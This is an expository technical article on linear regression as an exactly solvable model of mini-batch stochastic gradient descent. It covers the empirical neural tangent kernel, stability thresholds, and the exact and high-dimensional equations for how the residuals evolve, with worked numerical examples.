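# High-dimensional linear regression as a solvable model of stochastic gradient descent

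## The linear model, mini-batch SGD and the empirical neural tangent kernel

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training machine-learning models. It changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm draws a random sample of the training examples, called a mini-batch, and moves the parameters in the direction in which the error on that sample falls fastest. The learning rate scales the length of the move. Engineers train almost all neural networks with SGD or a close variant, but the equations of this training are non-linear, couple up to hundreds of billions of parameters, and have no general solution.

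Linear regression can be analyzed exactly. The model's outputs depend linearly on its parameters, and the usual measure of error is the squared difference between outputs and targets. "High-dimensional" means that examples and parameters are both numerous, as they are in modern machine learning. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare solvable settings of this kind with the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve fully and use to build intuition about systems they cannot solve. The formulation below comes from *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability* (Agarwala and Pennington, 2024), which studies when the randomness of SGD makes training unstable.

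### The model and its loss

Take D training examples, each with a single number as its target, and a model with P adjustable parameters. Write the parameters as a vector θ of length P and the model's outputs on all the training examples as a vector f(θ) of length D. The model is

f(θ) = f₀ + Jθ

where f₀ holds the outputs at θ = 0 and J, the Jacobian, is the D × P matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. In ordinary regression, row i of J is simply the list of features of example i. The word "linear" refers to the parameters alone. The features may be any functions of the input, however complicated, which is why polynomial regression can fit curves and still count as a linear model. A model with C outputs per example fits the same scheme if D counts outputs instead of examples.

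The residuals are the differences between outputs and targets, z = f(θ) − y, and the loss is

L = |z|²/(2D).

Such a model is overparameterised when P ≥ D and J has full row rank, meaning that no example's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others'. The equation Jθ = y − f₀ then has a solution for every y, so the model can reach zero training loss even if the targets are pure noise. If P > D, there are infinitely many solutions, and they form an affine subspace of dimension P − D.

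### One step of mini-batch SGD

At each step SGD picks B of the D examples at random. A convenient way to write the choice is a D × D diagonal selection matrix P_t, with exactly B ones on the diagonal at random positions and zeros everywhere else. (The subscript t counts steps and distinguishes the matrix from the number P.) Multiplying z by P_t keeps the residuals of the sampled examples and sets the rest to zero, so the loss on the mini-batch is zᵀP_t z/(2B) and its gradient is JᵀP_t z/B. With learning rate η, the step is

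θ ← θ − (η/B) JᵀP_t z.

The draws at different steps are independent. Most training software instead shuffles the data and uses every example once before repeating any. Assuming independent draws keeps the algebra short.

Now multiply both sides by J. Since f₀ and y never change, the change in z is J times the change in θ, and the step becomes

z ← z − η(D/B) Θ P_t z, with Θ = JJᵀ/D.

The factor D/B, the inverse of the batch fraction β, compensates for the examples left out of the batch. With D = 100 and B = 5, each example has a 5% chance of selection and each sampled residual is multiplied by 20, so the average step equals the step computed from the whole training set.

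This rule gives the next residuals from the current residuals, the random selection and the D × D matrix Θ, without using the parameters θ. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) describes the updates as closing in function space, meaning that they form a complete system in terms of the model's outputs. A model with 120 parameters and one with a million therefore have identical loss curves if they start from the same residuals, are trained on the same mini-batches and share the same Θ. The parameters can still be reconstructed from the record of residuals and selections, because every step adds a combination of the rows of J to θ.

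Closure fails for a general neural network because the derivatives in J depend on the current θ. As *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) points out, the outputs alone do not determine the kernel, so a rule for the outputs is incomplete until one fixes J. Closure also depends on the optimiser. Lookahead runs several SGD steps on a copy of the parameters and then moves the original part of the way towards the copy, and Agarwala writes it entirely in terms of residuals. This does not work for Adam, which rescales the step of each parameter separately, because the individual columns of J then matter and not only the products in JJᵀ.

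### The empirical neural tangent kernel

The matrix Θ is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). A kernel here measures the similarity between pairs of inputs, and the entry Θ_ij is the inner product of the gradients of the output on examples i and j, divided by D. Conventions differ on dividing by D. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for instance, defines the kernel as JJᵀ, without the division. Learning rates from works with different conventions need rescaling before they can be compared.

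If the mini-batch contains only example j, the update rule changes the residual of example i by −ηΘ_ij D z_j. The kernel entry Θ_ij therefore measures how much a gradient step on example j moves the prediction on example i. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that bases its account of training on this quantity, treats the kernel as a model-specific measure of similarity, in which two inputs are alike if learning one changes the answer to the other. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) derives the same relation for infinitely wide neural networks, where it holds at every step of training.

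Consider two training examples and a mini-batch of one, so that D = 2 and B = 1. Let Θ have 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, and let both residuals equal 1, so that the loss is 0.5. A step on the first example with η = 0.5 subtracts 1 from the first residual and 0.5 from the second. The first example now fits exactly, and the error on the second has halved although the step did not use it. If the off-diagonal entries are −0.5 instead, the same step raises the second residual to 1.5. The loss on the mini-batch still falls to zero, but the loss on the training set rises from 0.5 to 0.5625, which is a simple case of sampling noise in SGD.

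If Θ is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive, then for any pattern of residuals there is a change in the parameters that corrects it. For the linear model, Θ is positive definite exactly when J has full row rank.

Θ is also closely related to the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the P × P matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the parameters, is JᵀJ/D for the linear model. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as Θ. To see this, suppose that Θv = λv with λ > 0 and apply the Hessian to the vector Jᵀv:

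(JᵀJ/D) Jᵀv = Jᵀ(JJᵀ/D)v = λ Jᵀv.

The vector Jᵀv has squared length Dλ|v|², so it is not zero and is an eigenvector of the Hessian with the same eigenvalue λ. The same argument shows that every positive eigenvalue of the Hessian is also an eigenvalue of the kernel. In an overparameterised model, the two matrices share D positive eigenvalues. The Hessian's other P − D eigenvalues are zero, one for each independent direction in which the parameters can move without changing any output on the training set.

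For a non-linear model, the Hessian contains a second term, the sum of each example's residual times the second derivatives of its output, divided by D. This term shrinks as the residuals go to zero. Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022), in *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability*, rely on this to track the largest eigenvalue of the kernel instead of that of the Hessian near the end of training. Earlier in training, the two eigenvalues can differ.

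### Full-batch descent and the deterministic edge of stability

When B = D the selection matrix is the identity and the randomness vanishes. What remains is ordinary gradient descent, z ← (I − ηΘ)z. Because Θ is symmetric it has D perpendicular eigenvectors, and one can split the residuals into their components along these, the eigenmodes. Each eigenmode evolves by itself. A mode with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step, so after t steps it stands at (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its initial value. If c_α denotes the initial component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_α, the loss after t steps is

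L = (1/2D) Σ_α (1 − ηλ_α)²ᵗ c_α².

This is a complete solution. Modes with large eigenvalues correspond to patterns of error on which the gradients of many examples agree, or on which a few gradients are very large. If the learning rate is small, gradient descent removes these modes first and removes modes with small eigenvalues more slowly.

The behaviour of a mode depends only on the product ηλ. When ηλ is below 1, the mode shrinks steadily towards zero, and at exactly 1 it disappears in a single step. Between 1 and 2, the factor 1 − ηλ is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so each step overshoots and changes the sign of the residual, but the oscillation dies out. At 2, the mode alternates between two values indefinitely. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last, and the loss grows without limit.

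Full-batch descent therefore converges from every starting point only if ηλ_max < 2, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The condition ηλ_max = 2 is the deterministic edge of stability. The loss along each eigenvector of the Hessian is a parabola, and if its curvature λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands at a higher loss on the other side. A single such direction can make the run diverge, even if the other D − 1 modes converge.

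### Where the linear model comes from

Any smooth model is approximately linear in its parameters over a small enough region. Expanding a neural network's outputs to first order about a point θ₀ gives

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀)

with J evaluated at θ₀, and measuring the parameters from θ₀ turns this into the model above. The result, a linearised network, is still a non-linear function of its inputs. Deep linear networks, another popular object of theory, are the reverse case: they multiply several weight matrices together without any non-linearity in between, so they are linear in the inputs but not in the parameters, and the analysis here does not cover them. One common practice needs no approximation at all. If one freezes every layer except a linear last one, the network and its linearisation are the same thing.

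It is harder to establish whether the expansion stays accurate for a whole training run, and the first general answer was for very wide networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel and its name in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, where they studied fully connected networks with random initial weights as the number of units in each hidden layer goes to infinity. They proved that the kernel at initialisation, which is random in any finite network, converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the non-linearity and the variance of the initial weights, and that the kernel stays at that limit during training.

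A rough count shows why a wide network stays close to its linear model during training. Suppose the network has one hidden layer of n units, and its output is the sum of their contributions divided by √n. The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is then of order 1/√n, so a gradient step moves each weight by about 1/√n. The first-order effects of the n moves add up to n × 1/√n × 1/√n, a change of order 1 in the output. The second-order effects involve second derivatives of order 1/√n times squared moves of order 1/n, so their sum is of order 1/√n. As n grows, the correction to the linear model becomes negligible, while the outputs can still change as much as training requires.

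*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error of the linear model for gradient descent with steps of finite size. For a fixed training set, if the limiting kernel's smallest eigenvalue λ_min is positive and the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), the outputs of a network of width n stay within order 1/√n of those of its linearisation throughout training. This limit on the learning rate is lower than 2/λ_max, the point at which deterministic gradient descent on the linear model becomes unstable. The experiments also found agreement in settings the theorem does not cover. A modified wide residual network with 1,024 channels, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with momentum and mini-batches of 8, closely followed its linearised version. However, the learning rates were small enough for continuous-time equations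 to hold well, so the experiments do not test the linear model near its stability limits. The error also grew with the size of the dataset unless the width grew too.

The infinite-width kernel follows from the architecture by a recursive formula and involves no random draw, whereas the empirical kernel is a matrix computed from the gradients of a particular finite network at particular parameter values. In measurements by Lee and colleagues, the empirical kernel of a width-n network changed during training by an amount of order 1/n, while its distance from the infinite-width kernel was of order 1/√n. Accordingly, the empirical kernel at initialisation predicted the training of finite networks better than the infinite-width kernel did. Here Θ always means the empirical kernel. The linear model does not require infinite width, and its equations are exact for any D and P if J is constant.

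Simon and colleagues stress that a network in this limit does not learn features, because the activations of its hidden units on a given input barely change during training. They also stress that linearised models often need more data than real networks. Dividing the output by n instead of √n leads to a different infinite-width limit, in which features change and the linear description fails. Most real networks lie somewhere between these two limits, and their kernels change during training.

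Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a new task, may be closer to the linear case because the parameters tend to stay near their starting point. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, enforce this with a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Their bound on how far the parameters can move levels off with time, whereas the bound without the penalty keeps growing. Their bound on the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearisation matters most here, but it is weaker and still grows roughly in proportion to training time. Too strong a penalty can also hurt performance on the new task. They note that earlier work on language models had found fine-tuning runs that were not close to linear.

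### The spectrum of random data

Everything in the linear model depends on Θ, so a concrete example requires choosing J. The simplest choice is to draw its entries independently at random with mean 0 and variance 1. Agarwala and Pennington use Gaussian entries with D = 100 and P = 120.

Each diagonal entry of Θ is then a sum of 120 squares divided by 100, or about 1.2. The off-diagonal entries average zero and have a typical size of √120/100, about 0.11. It would be natural to guess that such a matrix behaves like 1.2 times the identity, with all its eigenvalues near 1.2. It does not. Each row has 99 off-diagonal entries, their squares add up to roughly 1.2, and together they spread the eigenvalues widely. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967, gives the spread exactly in the limit of large D and P at a fixed ratio. For P ≥ D and this normalisation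 the eigenvalues fill the interval from λ₋ = (√(P/D) − 1)² to λ₊ = (√(P/D) + 1)², with density

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ).

With P/D = 1.2, the mean is 1.2, the upper end is about 4.4 and the lower end is about 0.009. The values for a single random 100 × 120 matrix differ slightly from these. The ratio of the upper end to the lower is nearly 500, even though the data have no structure. This ratio falls as P/D grows and is infinite at P = D, where the lower end is zero.

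The deterministic edge of stability for this spectrum is η = 2/4.39, or about 0.46. The table lists the factor by which each full-batch step multiplies a mode at three learning rates.

| Eigenvalue | η = 0.1 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 (lower end) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 1.2 (mean) | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 4.39 (upper end) | 0.56 | −0.76 | −1.20 |

At η = 0.4, the top mode oscillates and dies out within a few dozen steps, while the slowest mode takes about 190 steps to halve. Raising η to 0.5 speeds up the slowest mode's decay only slightly but makes the top mode grow more than 7,000-fold in 50 steps.

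Independent entries are an easy test case. Agarwala and Pennington also examine a more dispersed spectrum, with eigenvalues 1/(α² + 1) for α = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. Both cases use the same update rule and differ only in their eigenvalues.

### What "solvable" means

Many analyses of gradient descent replace the discrete steps with a continuous flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. Jacot and colleagues do this, and in their solution each mode decays exponentially in time. In our notation, the flow multiplies each mode by e^(−ηλ) per step, while the discrete rule multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. At ηλ = 0.1 the two factors are close, 0.905 and 0.9. At ηλ = 2.1 the mode decays rapidly under the flow but grows in magnitude by 10% a step under the discrete rule. The continuous flow cannot have an edge of stability, so any account of divergence has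 to keep the steps finite.

For the linear model with squared loss, a single SGD run has no useful closed formula, because it multiplies the residuals z by a long product of random matrices I − η(D/B)ΘP_t. The selection matrix P_t acts on individual examples and the kernel Θ on eigenmodes, so each draw mixes modes that full-batch descent would leave separate. But the step is linear in z, and each new draw P_t is independent of earlier draws and residuals. The average of the residuals over all possible draws therefore obeys an exact equation for any η and any B, and so does the average of their pairwise products. The first equation is the full-batch rule, z ← (I − ηΘ)z, applied to the mean. It does not determine the loss, which depends on the squared residuals. If half of all runs end with a residual of +10 and half with −10, the mean residual is zero but the loss is large.

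## The exact evolution of the mean and covariance of the residuals

The mean squares of the residuals give the expected loss, but they do not suffice to predict the next step, because a step on one example also moves the residuals of the others, and the outcome depends on whether two residuals tend to have the same sign. The calculation therefore follows the average product of every pair of residuals. These averages form the D × D second-moment matrix

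S_t = E[z_t z_tᵀ],

where E denotes the average over all possible sequences of mini-batches. Its diagonal holds the mean squares, and their sum divided by 2D is the expected loss. If m_t = E[z_t] is the mean residual vector, then S_t − m_t m_tᵀ is the covariance of the residuals, which measures how widely separate runs scatter around their mean.

### Averaging over the choice of batch

Randomness enters the update rule only through the selection matrix P, and the derivation needs two averages of it. Each example has probability B/D of being in the batch, so

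E[P] = βI.

The second average concerns the product PMP, where M is any fixed D × D matrix. Entry (i, j) of PMP equals M_ij if the batch contains both i and j, and zero otherwise. On the diagonal i and j are the same example, and the probability is β. Off the diagonal, once i is in the batch, B − 1 places remain for the D − 1 other examples, so j joins it with probability β̃ = (B − 1)/(D − 1). This gives

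E[PMP] = ββ̃M + β(1 − β̃) diag(M),

where diag(M) keeps the diagonal of M and sets everything else to zero.

With D = 100 and B = 5, a given pair of examples shares a batch with probability 0.00202. If examples entered the batch independently, it would be 0.05² = 0.0025. The probability is lower because each example in the batch takes a place that another could have had. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026) expresses this difference as a negative covariance between the selections of any two examples, −B(D − B)/(D²(D − 1)), which is about −0.0005 here.

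### The mean follows full-batch descent

In terms of the batch fraction, the update rule is z_{t+1} = z_t − (η/β)ΘP_t z_t. The draw P_t is independent of z_t, so averaging replaces P_t with βI and the factor β cancels:

m_{t+1} = (I − ηΘ) m_t.

This is the same condition as for full-batch gradient descent. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2023) proves the corresponding result for the parameters of a general model with dynamics linearised around a minimum. The mean also stays bounded there exactly when η ≤ 2/λ_max, whatever the batch size.

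A case with two examples can be checked by hand. Let both feature vectors have length 1 and their inner product be 0.5. Since D = 2, the kernel Θ has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it. Take B = 1, η = 1 and z = (1, 1). As in the earlier two-example case, a step removes the sampled residual and halves the other, which leaves (0, 0.5) or (0.5, 0), with mean (0.25, 0.25). The full-batch step also gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for each residual.

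After a second independent draw there are four equally likely outcomes: (0, 0.5), (−0.25, 0), (0, −0.25) and (0.5, 0). Their mean is (0.0625, 0.0625), which again equals the full-batch value. With shuffling, the second step has to use the example that the first step left out, so only (−0.25, 0) and (0, −0.25) remain, and their mean is (−0.125, −0.125) instead. The means differ because the first batch determines both the residuals and the second batch, which are therefore not independent. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) shows that, for general losses, the expected parameters after one shuffled pass through the data also differ from those after the same number of full-batch steps. In this example shuffling reduces the expected loss after two steps from about 0.039 to 0.016, but the exact equations here describe only independent draws.

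### The equation for the second moments

To find S_{t+1}, multiply the new residual vector by its own transpose. Dropping the subscript t on the right, the product is

z_{t+1}z_{t+1}ᵀ = zzᵀ − (η/β)(ΘPzzᵀ + zzᵀPΘ) + (η²/β²) ΘPzzᵀPΘ.

The terms in the first bracket contain P once, so averaging over the batch turns P into βI. The last term contains PzzᵀP, to which the second average applies with M = zzᵀ. Averaging over z as well gives

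S_{t+1} = S − η(ΘS + SΘ) + η²(β̃/β) ΘSΘ + η²((1 − β̃)/β) Θ diag(S) Θ.

Agarwala and Pennington base their analysis on this equation. The terms of order η describe the intended effect of the step, which is to reduce the residuals. The two terms of order η² come from the square of the step. The term with ΘSΘ also appears in full-batch descent, with coefficient η². The term with diag(S) contains only the squares of individual residuals. It arises because the square of a residual enters the sum whenever its example is sampled, which happens with probability β, while the product of two different residuals enters only when both examples are sampled, which happens with the much smaller probability ββ̃.

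It is easier to see what the noise does if one separates it from full-batch descent. Adding and subtracting η²ΘSΘ gives

S_{t+1} = (I − ηΘ) S (I − ηΘ) + γη² Θ[D diag(S) − S]Θ, with γ = (D − B)/(B(D − 1)).

The first term is the effect of a full-batch step on S, and the second is the effect of sampling. *A view of mini-batch SGD via generating functions* (Velikanov, Kuznedelev and Yarotsky, 2022) proved the equation in this form, including a version with momentum.

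The factor γ is 1 for B = 1, roughly 1/B for batches much smaller than the dataset, and 0 for B = D. In the last case, β̃ = 1 and the noise term vanishes, so the equation reduces to full-batch descent. This depends on drawing the examples of a batch without repetition. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) compares sampling with and without repetition, and drawing with repetition replaces γ by 1/B. Some noise then remains even at B = D, because a batch of D draws misses about 37% of the examples when D is large.

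Mulayoff and Michaeli interpret γ as a probability. They consider an algorithm that takes a step on a single random example with probability γ and a full-batch step otherwise, and they prove that it becomes unstable at the same learning rate as SGD with batch size B. For the linear model, the two algorithms also have the same expected loss at every step, because averaging the two kinds of step reproduces the equation above term by term. With D = 100 and B = 5, γ is about 0.19, so SGD has the same expected loss as an algorithm that uses the whole dataset in about four steps out of five and a single example in the rest.

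### What the noise does to the eigenmodes

The sampling term follows from a standard result in survey statistics, given by Zantedeschi and Muthuraman. When B items are sampled from a finite population of D, the covariance of the sample average is (1/B)(1 − B/D) times the population covariance, computed with D − 1 in the denominator. The change in the residuals is −η times the average over the batch of the vectors DΘe_i z_i, where Θe_i is column i of the kernel. Applying the result to these vectors and multiplying by η² gives exactly the sampling term. The factor 1 − B/D is appropriate when SGD reuses a fixed dataset, as it does here, and disappears when every batch consists of fresh data. The derivation does not assume that the noise is Gaussian.

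The noise term is a covariance, so it cannot reduce the mean square of the residuals in any direction. A mini-batch step therefore never has a lower expected loss than a full-batch step from the same residuals at the same learning rate, although it needs B gradient evaluations instead of D.

In the two-example case, γ = 1 and every entry of S starts at 1. Every entry of the full-batch term is 0.0625. The matrix 2 diag(S) − S has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, and multiplying it by Θ on both sides scales it by 0.25², so the noise term has 0.0625 on the diagonal and −0.0625 off it. The sum has 0.125 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Averaging over the two outcomes directly gives the same result, because each residual is 0 in one outcome and 0.5 in the other, so its mean square is 0.125, and the product of the two residuals is always 0.

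In this case, the kernel has eigenvectors along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.75, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.25. The table shows how one step changes the mode energy, which is the expected squared size of the residuals along an eigenvector.

| | Energy along (1, 1) | Energy along (1, −1) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After a full-batch step | 0.125 | 0 | 0.03125 |
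| After a mini-batch step | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Full-batch descent keeps the eigenmodes separate, so it would never produce an error along (1, −1). Mini-batch SGD produces one at the first step, because P turns (1, 1) into (1, 0) or (0, 1), each an equal mixture of both eigenvectors. In a larger problem, removing most entries of one eigenvector usually leaves a vector that overlaps with many others.

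For a general kernel, let v be a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, let v_i be its entry for example i, and let s be the energy of its mode. The noise adds

γη²λ² (D Σ_i v_i² E[z_i²] − s)

to this energy at each step. The weights v_i² sum to 1, so the first part in the bracket is D times a weighted average of the squared residuals. A mode gains energy from errors on the examples where its eigenvector is large, even if those errors belong to other modes. The factor λ² means that modes with large eigenvalues receive the most noise, other things being equal. In this sense sampling moves energy between eigenmodes, but it does not conserve the total, and the doubled loss in the table is entirely due to energy that the noise has added.

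The noise depends on the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. If an eigenvector has entries of equal size on all D examples, the bracket equals E|z|² − s, the total energy of the other modes. If it is concentrated on a single example, which happens when the examples' feature vectors are orthogonal, the bracket equals (D − 1)s, and the mode receives noise only from itself. Velikanov and colleagues prove that with the Hessian and the second moments of the parameters held fixed, the noise in a chosen mode can take any value between these extremes. For a mode that accounts for a sizeable share of the loss, the extremes differ by a factor of order D. The eigenvalues and the initial size of each mode determine the loss of full-batch training, but they are not enough to predict the loss of mini-batch SGD exactly.

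If every eigenvalue is positive, dividing each mode's noise by λ² and summing over the modes gives γη²(D − 1)E|z|². This formula holds for any eigenvectors, which affect only how the total is divided among the modes.

The noise is also proportional to the squared residuals, so it fades as the fit improves. An overparameterised model can therefore reach zero loss at a constant learning rate. The equation for S also holds for a model that cannot fit all its targets, but the remaining residuals keep producing noise. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which it outputs on each of two examples, and the targets are 1 and −1. The loss is lowest at θ = 0, where it is 0.5. SGD with B = 1 moves θ a fraction η of the way towards 1 or −1 at each step, so θ never settles. The mean of θ² approaches η/(2 − η), which puts the expected loss above its minimum by about 0.026 at η = 0.1 and 0.013 at η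 = 0.05. Mulayoff and Michaeli derive the general formula for this excess near a minimum, and it is also roughly proportional to η when η is small.

### Orthogonal examples

The equations become especially simple when the feature vectors of all examples are orthogonal and equally long, so that Θ = λI. A step on one example then leaves the other residuals alone. In the equation for S, the two terms of order η² combine on the diagonal, because β̃/β + (1 − β̃)/β = 1/β, and every step multiplies each mean square by

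1 − 2ηλ + η²λ²/β.

The same factor follows directly from the update rule. With probability β, the batch contains the example and the step multiplies its residual by 1 − ηλ/β. Otherwise the residual stays the same. Each step therefore multiplies the mean square by β(1 − ηλ/β)² + 1 − β, which expands to the expression above.

With D = 100, B = 5, λ = 1 and η = 0.15, the mean residual is multiplied by 0.85 at each step, as in full-batch descent, but the mean square is multiplied by 1.15. After 50 steps the mean has fallen to 0.0003 of its initial value, while the mean square, and therefore the expected loss, has grown more than 1,000-fold.

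Individual runs show how both can happen. A sampled residual is multiplied by 1 − 0.15/0.05 = −2, so it changes sign and doubles in size, while a residual outside the batch stays the same. Since no residual ever shrinks in size, the mean approaches zero only because positive residuals in some runs cancel negative ones in others.

The mean square grows whenever ηλ exceeds 2β, which is 0.1 in this example. Full-batch descent on the same data would converge for ηλ up to 2, a learning rate 20 times as high. At η = 0.05, half the limit for mini-batches, each step sets the sampled residuals to zero and the mean square falls by 5%, the fastest rate possible here. Orthogonal examples are an extreme case, and finding the threshold for a general kernel takes more work.

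### Why the equations close, and how many there are

The mean and covariance of the residuals obey equations of their own because the step is linear in z and each draw is independent of the current residuals. This is unusual for a random process. Since the step is linear, a product of two new residuals is a sum of products of two old ones. Since the draw is independent of z_t, we can average over the new batch with z_t fixed, and then average over z_t. Mulayoff and Michaeli derive their equation for the parameters from the same two facts. The argument also works for products of more than two residuals. Velikanov and colleagues note that the moments of any order n depend only on the moments of order n at the previous step.

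Both the squared loss and the linear model are necessary for this. If the loss on a single residual z were z⁴/4, gradient descent on the model f = θ would give z ← z − ηz³. The new mean of z² would then depend on the old means of z⁴ and z⁶, and the new mean of z⁴ would depend on powers up to z¹². Each equation would require further ones, without end. The same difficulty arises in a neural network with squared loss, because the kernel changes with the parameters.

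In general, no single equation describes how the expected loss evolves, because residuals with the same loss can have different expected losses after the next step. In the two-example case, z = (1, 1) and z = (1, −1) both have a loss of 0.5. One step from the first gives an expected loss of 0.0625. From the second, a step on either example sets one residual to zero and multiplies the other by 1.5, which raises the loss to 0.5625. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same distinction for the parameters of a linearised model, where the full set of second moments obeys a closed linear equation but the expected squared distance from the minimum does not.

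Tracking the mode energies is also not enough, because each residual z_i is a weighted sum of all the eigenmodes. Its square therefore contains products of different modes, which enter the noise term through diag(S). The exact description needs all D² entries of S, of which D(D + 1)/2 are distinct because S is symmetric. For D = 100, that is 5,050 entries.

Because the equation is linear in S, stacking the columns of S into a vector of length D² turns each step into multiplication by a fixed D² × D² matrix T. The second moments shrink to zero from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of T are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Agarwala and Pennington compute the largest eigenvalue numerically for D = 100, where T has 100 million entries. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, S would have 2.5 billion entries and T more than 10¹⁸. Applying the equation step by step avoids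 building T, but each step still involves multiplying 50,000 × 50,000 matrices. When the kernel's eigenvectors are delocalised, meaning spread roughly evenly over all the training examples, the products of different modes nearly cancel in the noise term, and D equations, one for each mode energy, are enough.

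## The high-dimensional limit: one equation per eigenmode

Two steps reduce the exact equation for S to one equation per mode energy. The first drops the correlations between different eigenmodes, and the second replaces the detailed coupling between their energies with a constant. Both steps rely on delocalised eigenvectors and a large training set.

### Second moments in the eigenbasis

Write the kernel as Θ = VΛVᵀ. Column α of V is the unit eigenvector v_α with eigenvalue λ_α, and V_iα is the entry of that eigenvector for example i. In this basis the second-moment matrix becomes VᵀSV. Its diagonal entries are the mode energies

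q_α = E[(v_α·z)²],

and its off-diagonal entries q_μν = E[(v_μ·z)(v_ν·z)] are correlations between different modes. A rotation does not change the length of z, so the mode energies add up to E|z|², which is 2D times the expected loss.

The full-batch part of a step multiplies q_α by (1 − ηλ_α)² and needs no other entry. The noise part depends on the average squared residual, weighted by the squared entries of v_α. Expanding each residual z_i in eigenmodes gives

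Σ_i V_iα² E[z_i²] = Σ_μ C_αμ q_μ + Σ_{μ≠ν} (Σ_i V_iα² V_iμ V_iν) q_μν, with C_αμ = Σ_i V_iα² V_iμ².

The entry C_αμ of the coupling matrix C determines how much noise mode α picks up from errors in mode μ. It is large if the eigenvectors α and μ are large on the same examples. Every row of C sums to 1. If each eigenvector is nonzero on only one example, C is the identity matrix. If every entry of V is ±1/√D, every entry of C is 1/D.

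Agarwala and Pennington obtain a closed system of D equations by dropping the second sum, which contains the correlations. The correlations can initially be as large as the energies, because a run starts from one definite residual vector and q_μν is the product of two of its components. But their coefficients are small. C_αμ is a sum of D positive terms of about 1/D² each, so it is about 1/D. In the coefficient of q_μν, the terms have both signs and largely cancel, leaving a typical size of D^(−3/2). There are about D times as many correlations as energies, but if their signs are unrelated to the eigenvectors, their contributions also largely cancel, and their sum is smaller than the energy term by a factor of about √D.

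### Why delocalised eigenvectors simplify the coupling

If the eigenvectors point in random directions, as they do for a Jacobian with independent Gaussian entries, the squared entries of each eigenvector average 1/D, and different eigenvectors don't tend to be large on the same examples. C_αμ is therefore a sum of D products that average about 1/D², so it is close to 1/D. The typical deviation is 20% for D = 100 and 2% for D = 10,000. The diagonal entries of C are instead about 3/D, because they are sums of fourth powers, which the largest eigenvector entries dominate. Each is only one of D entries in its row, so the difference matters only if a single mode carries a large share of the total energy.

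Let Q = Σ_μ q_μ be the total energy. With 1/D for every entry of C, the noise that a step adds to mode α is

γη²λ_α² (Q − q_α), with γ = (D − B)/(B(D − 1)) as before.

This is the exact noise found earlier for eigenvectors with entries of equal size, as in the two-example case. For random eigenvectors, the larger diagonal of C changes the bracket to about Q + q_α. Velikanov and colleagues cover both cases with the bracket Q − τq_α, where τ is adjustable. They prove that τ = 1 is exact for inputs on a regular periodic grid if the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs. They also cite Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan's result that τ = −1 is exact for Gaussian features. With τ = 1, their approximation closely matched the training loss of a neural network on MNIST images of handwritten digits at batch sizes of 10 and 100.

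In a large problem where no mode dominates, q_α is negligible next to Q, and γ differs from 1/B − 1/D only by a factor D/(D − 1). This leaves the high-dimensional rule

q_α ← (1 − ηλ_α)² q_α + (1/B − 1/D) η²λ_α² Q.

Each mode shrinks as it would in full-batch descent and receives a share of the total energy in proportion to λ_α². The eigenvectors no longer appear in the equations. When B is a fixed fraction of D, the share a mode receives and the mode's own energy are both of order Q/D, so the noise does not disappear as D grows.

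The rule is inaccurate for very small problems. In the two-example case, with η = 1 and B = 1, it gives a total energy of 0.75 after one step, three times the exact value of 0.25. But it is exact when the feature vectors are orthogonal and equally long. All eigenvalues then equal λ, and summing the D equations shows that each step multiplies Q by 1 − 2ηλ + η²λ²/β, the same factor as in the exact calculation. Every direction is an eigenvector of λI, so one can choose delocalised eigenvectors even though the examples do not interact.

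### When the reduction holds

Even delocalised eigenvectors have very uneven entries. In a random direction, about one squared entry in twenty exceeds 4/D, while many are close to zero. An error on one example therefore changes some modes much more than others. The loss depends only on the sum over all modes, where this unevenness averages out.

*SGD in the Large* (Paquette, Lee and colleagues, 2021) calls this its key lemma. For a fixed example i, it replaces V_iα² with 1/D in sums of the form Σ_α w_α V_iα², where the weights w_α are bounded and depend on the eigenvalues. *Trajectory of Mini-Batch Momentum Batch Size Saturation and Convergence in High Dimensions* (Lee, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses the same lemma for larger batches. It shows that over any fixed number of steps the replacement changes the loss by at most about D^(−1/2), apart from factors that grow more slowly than any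 power of D. Both proofs assume uniformly random eigenvectors, the strongest form of delocalisation.

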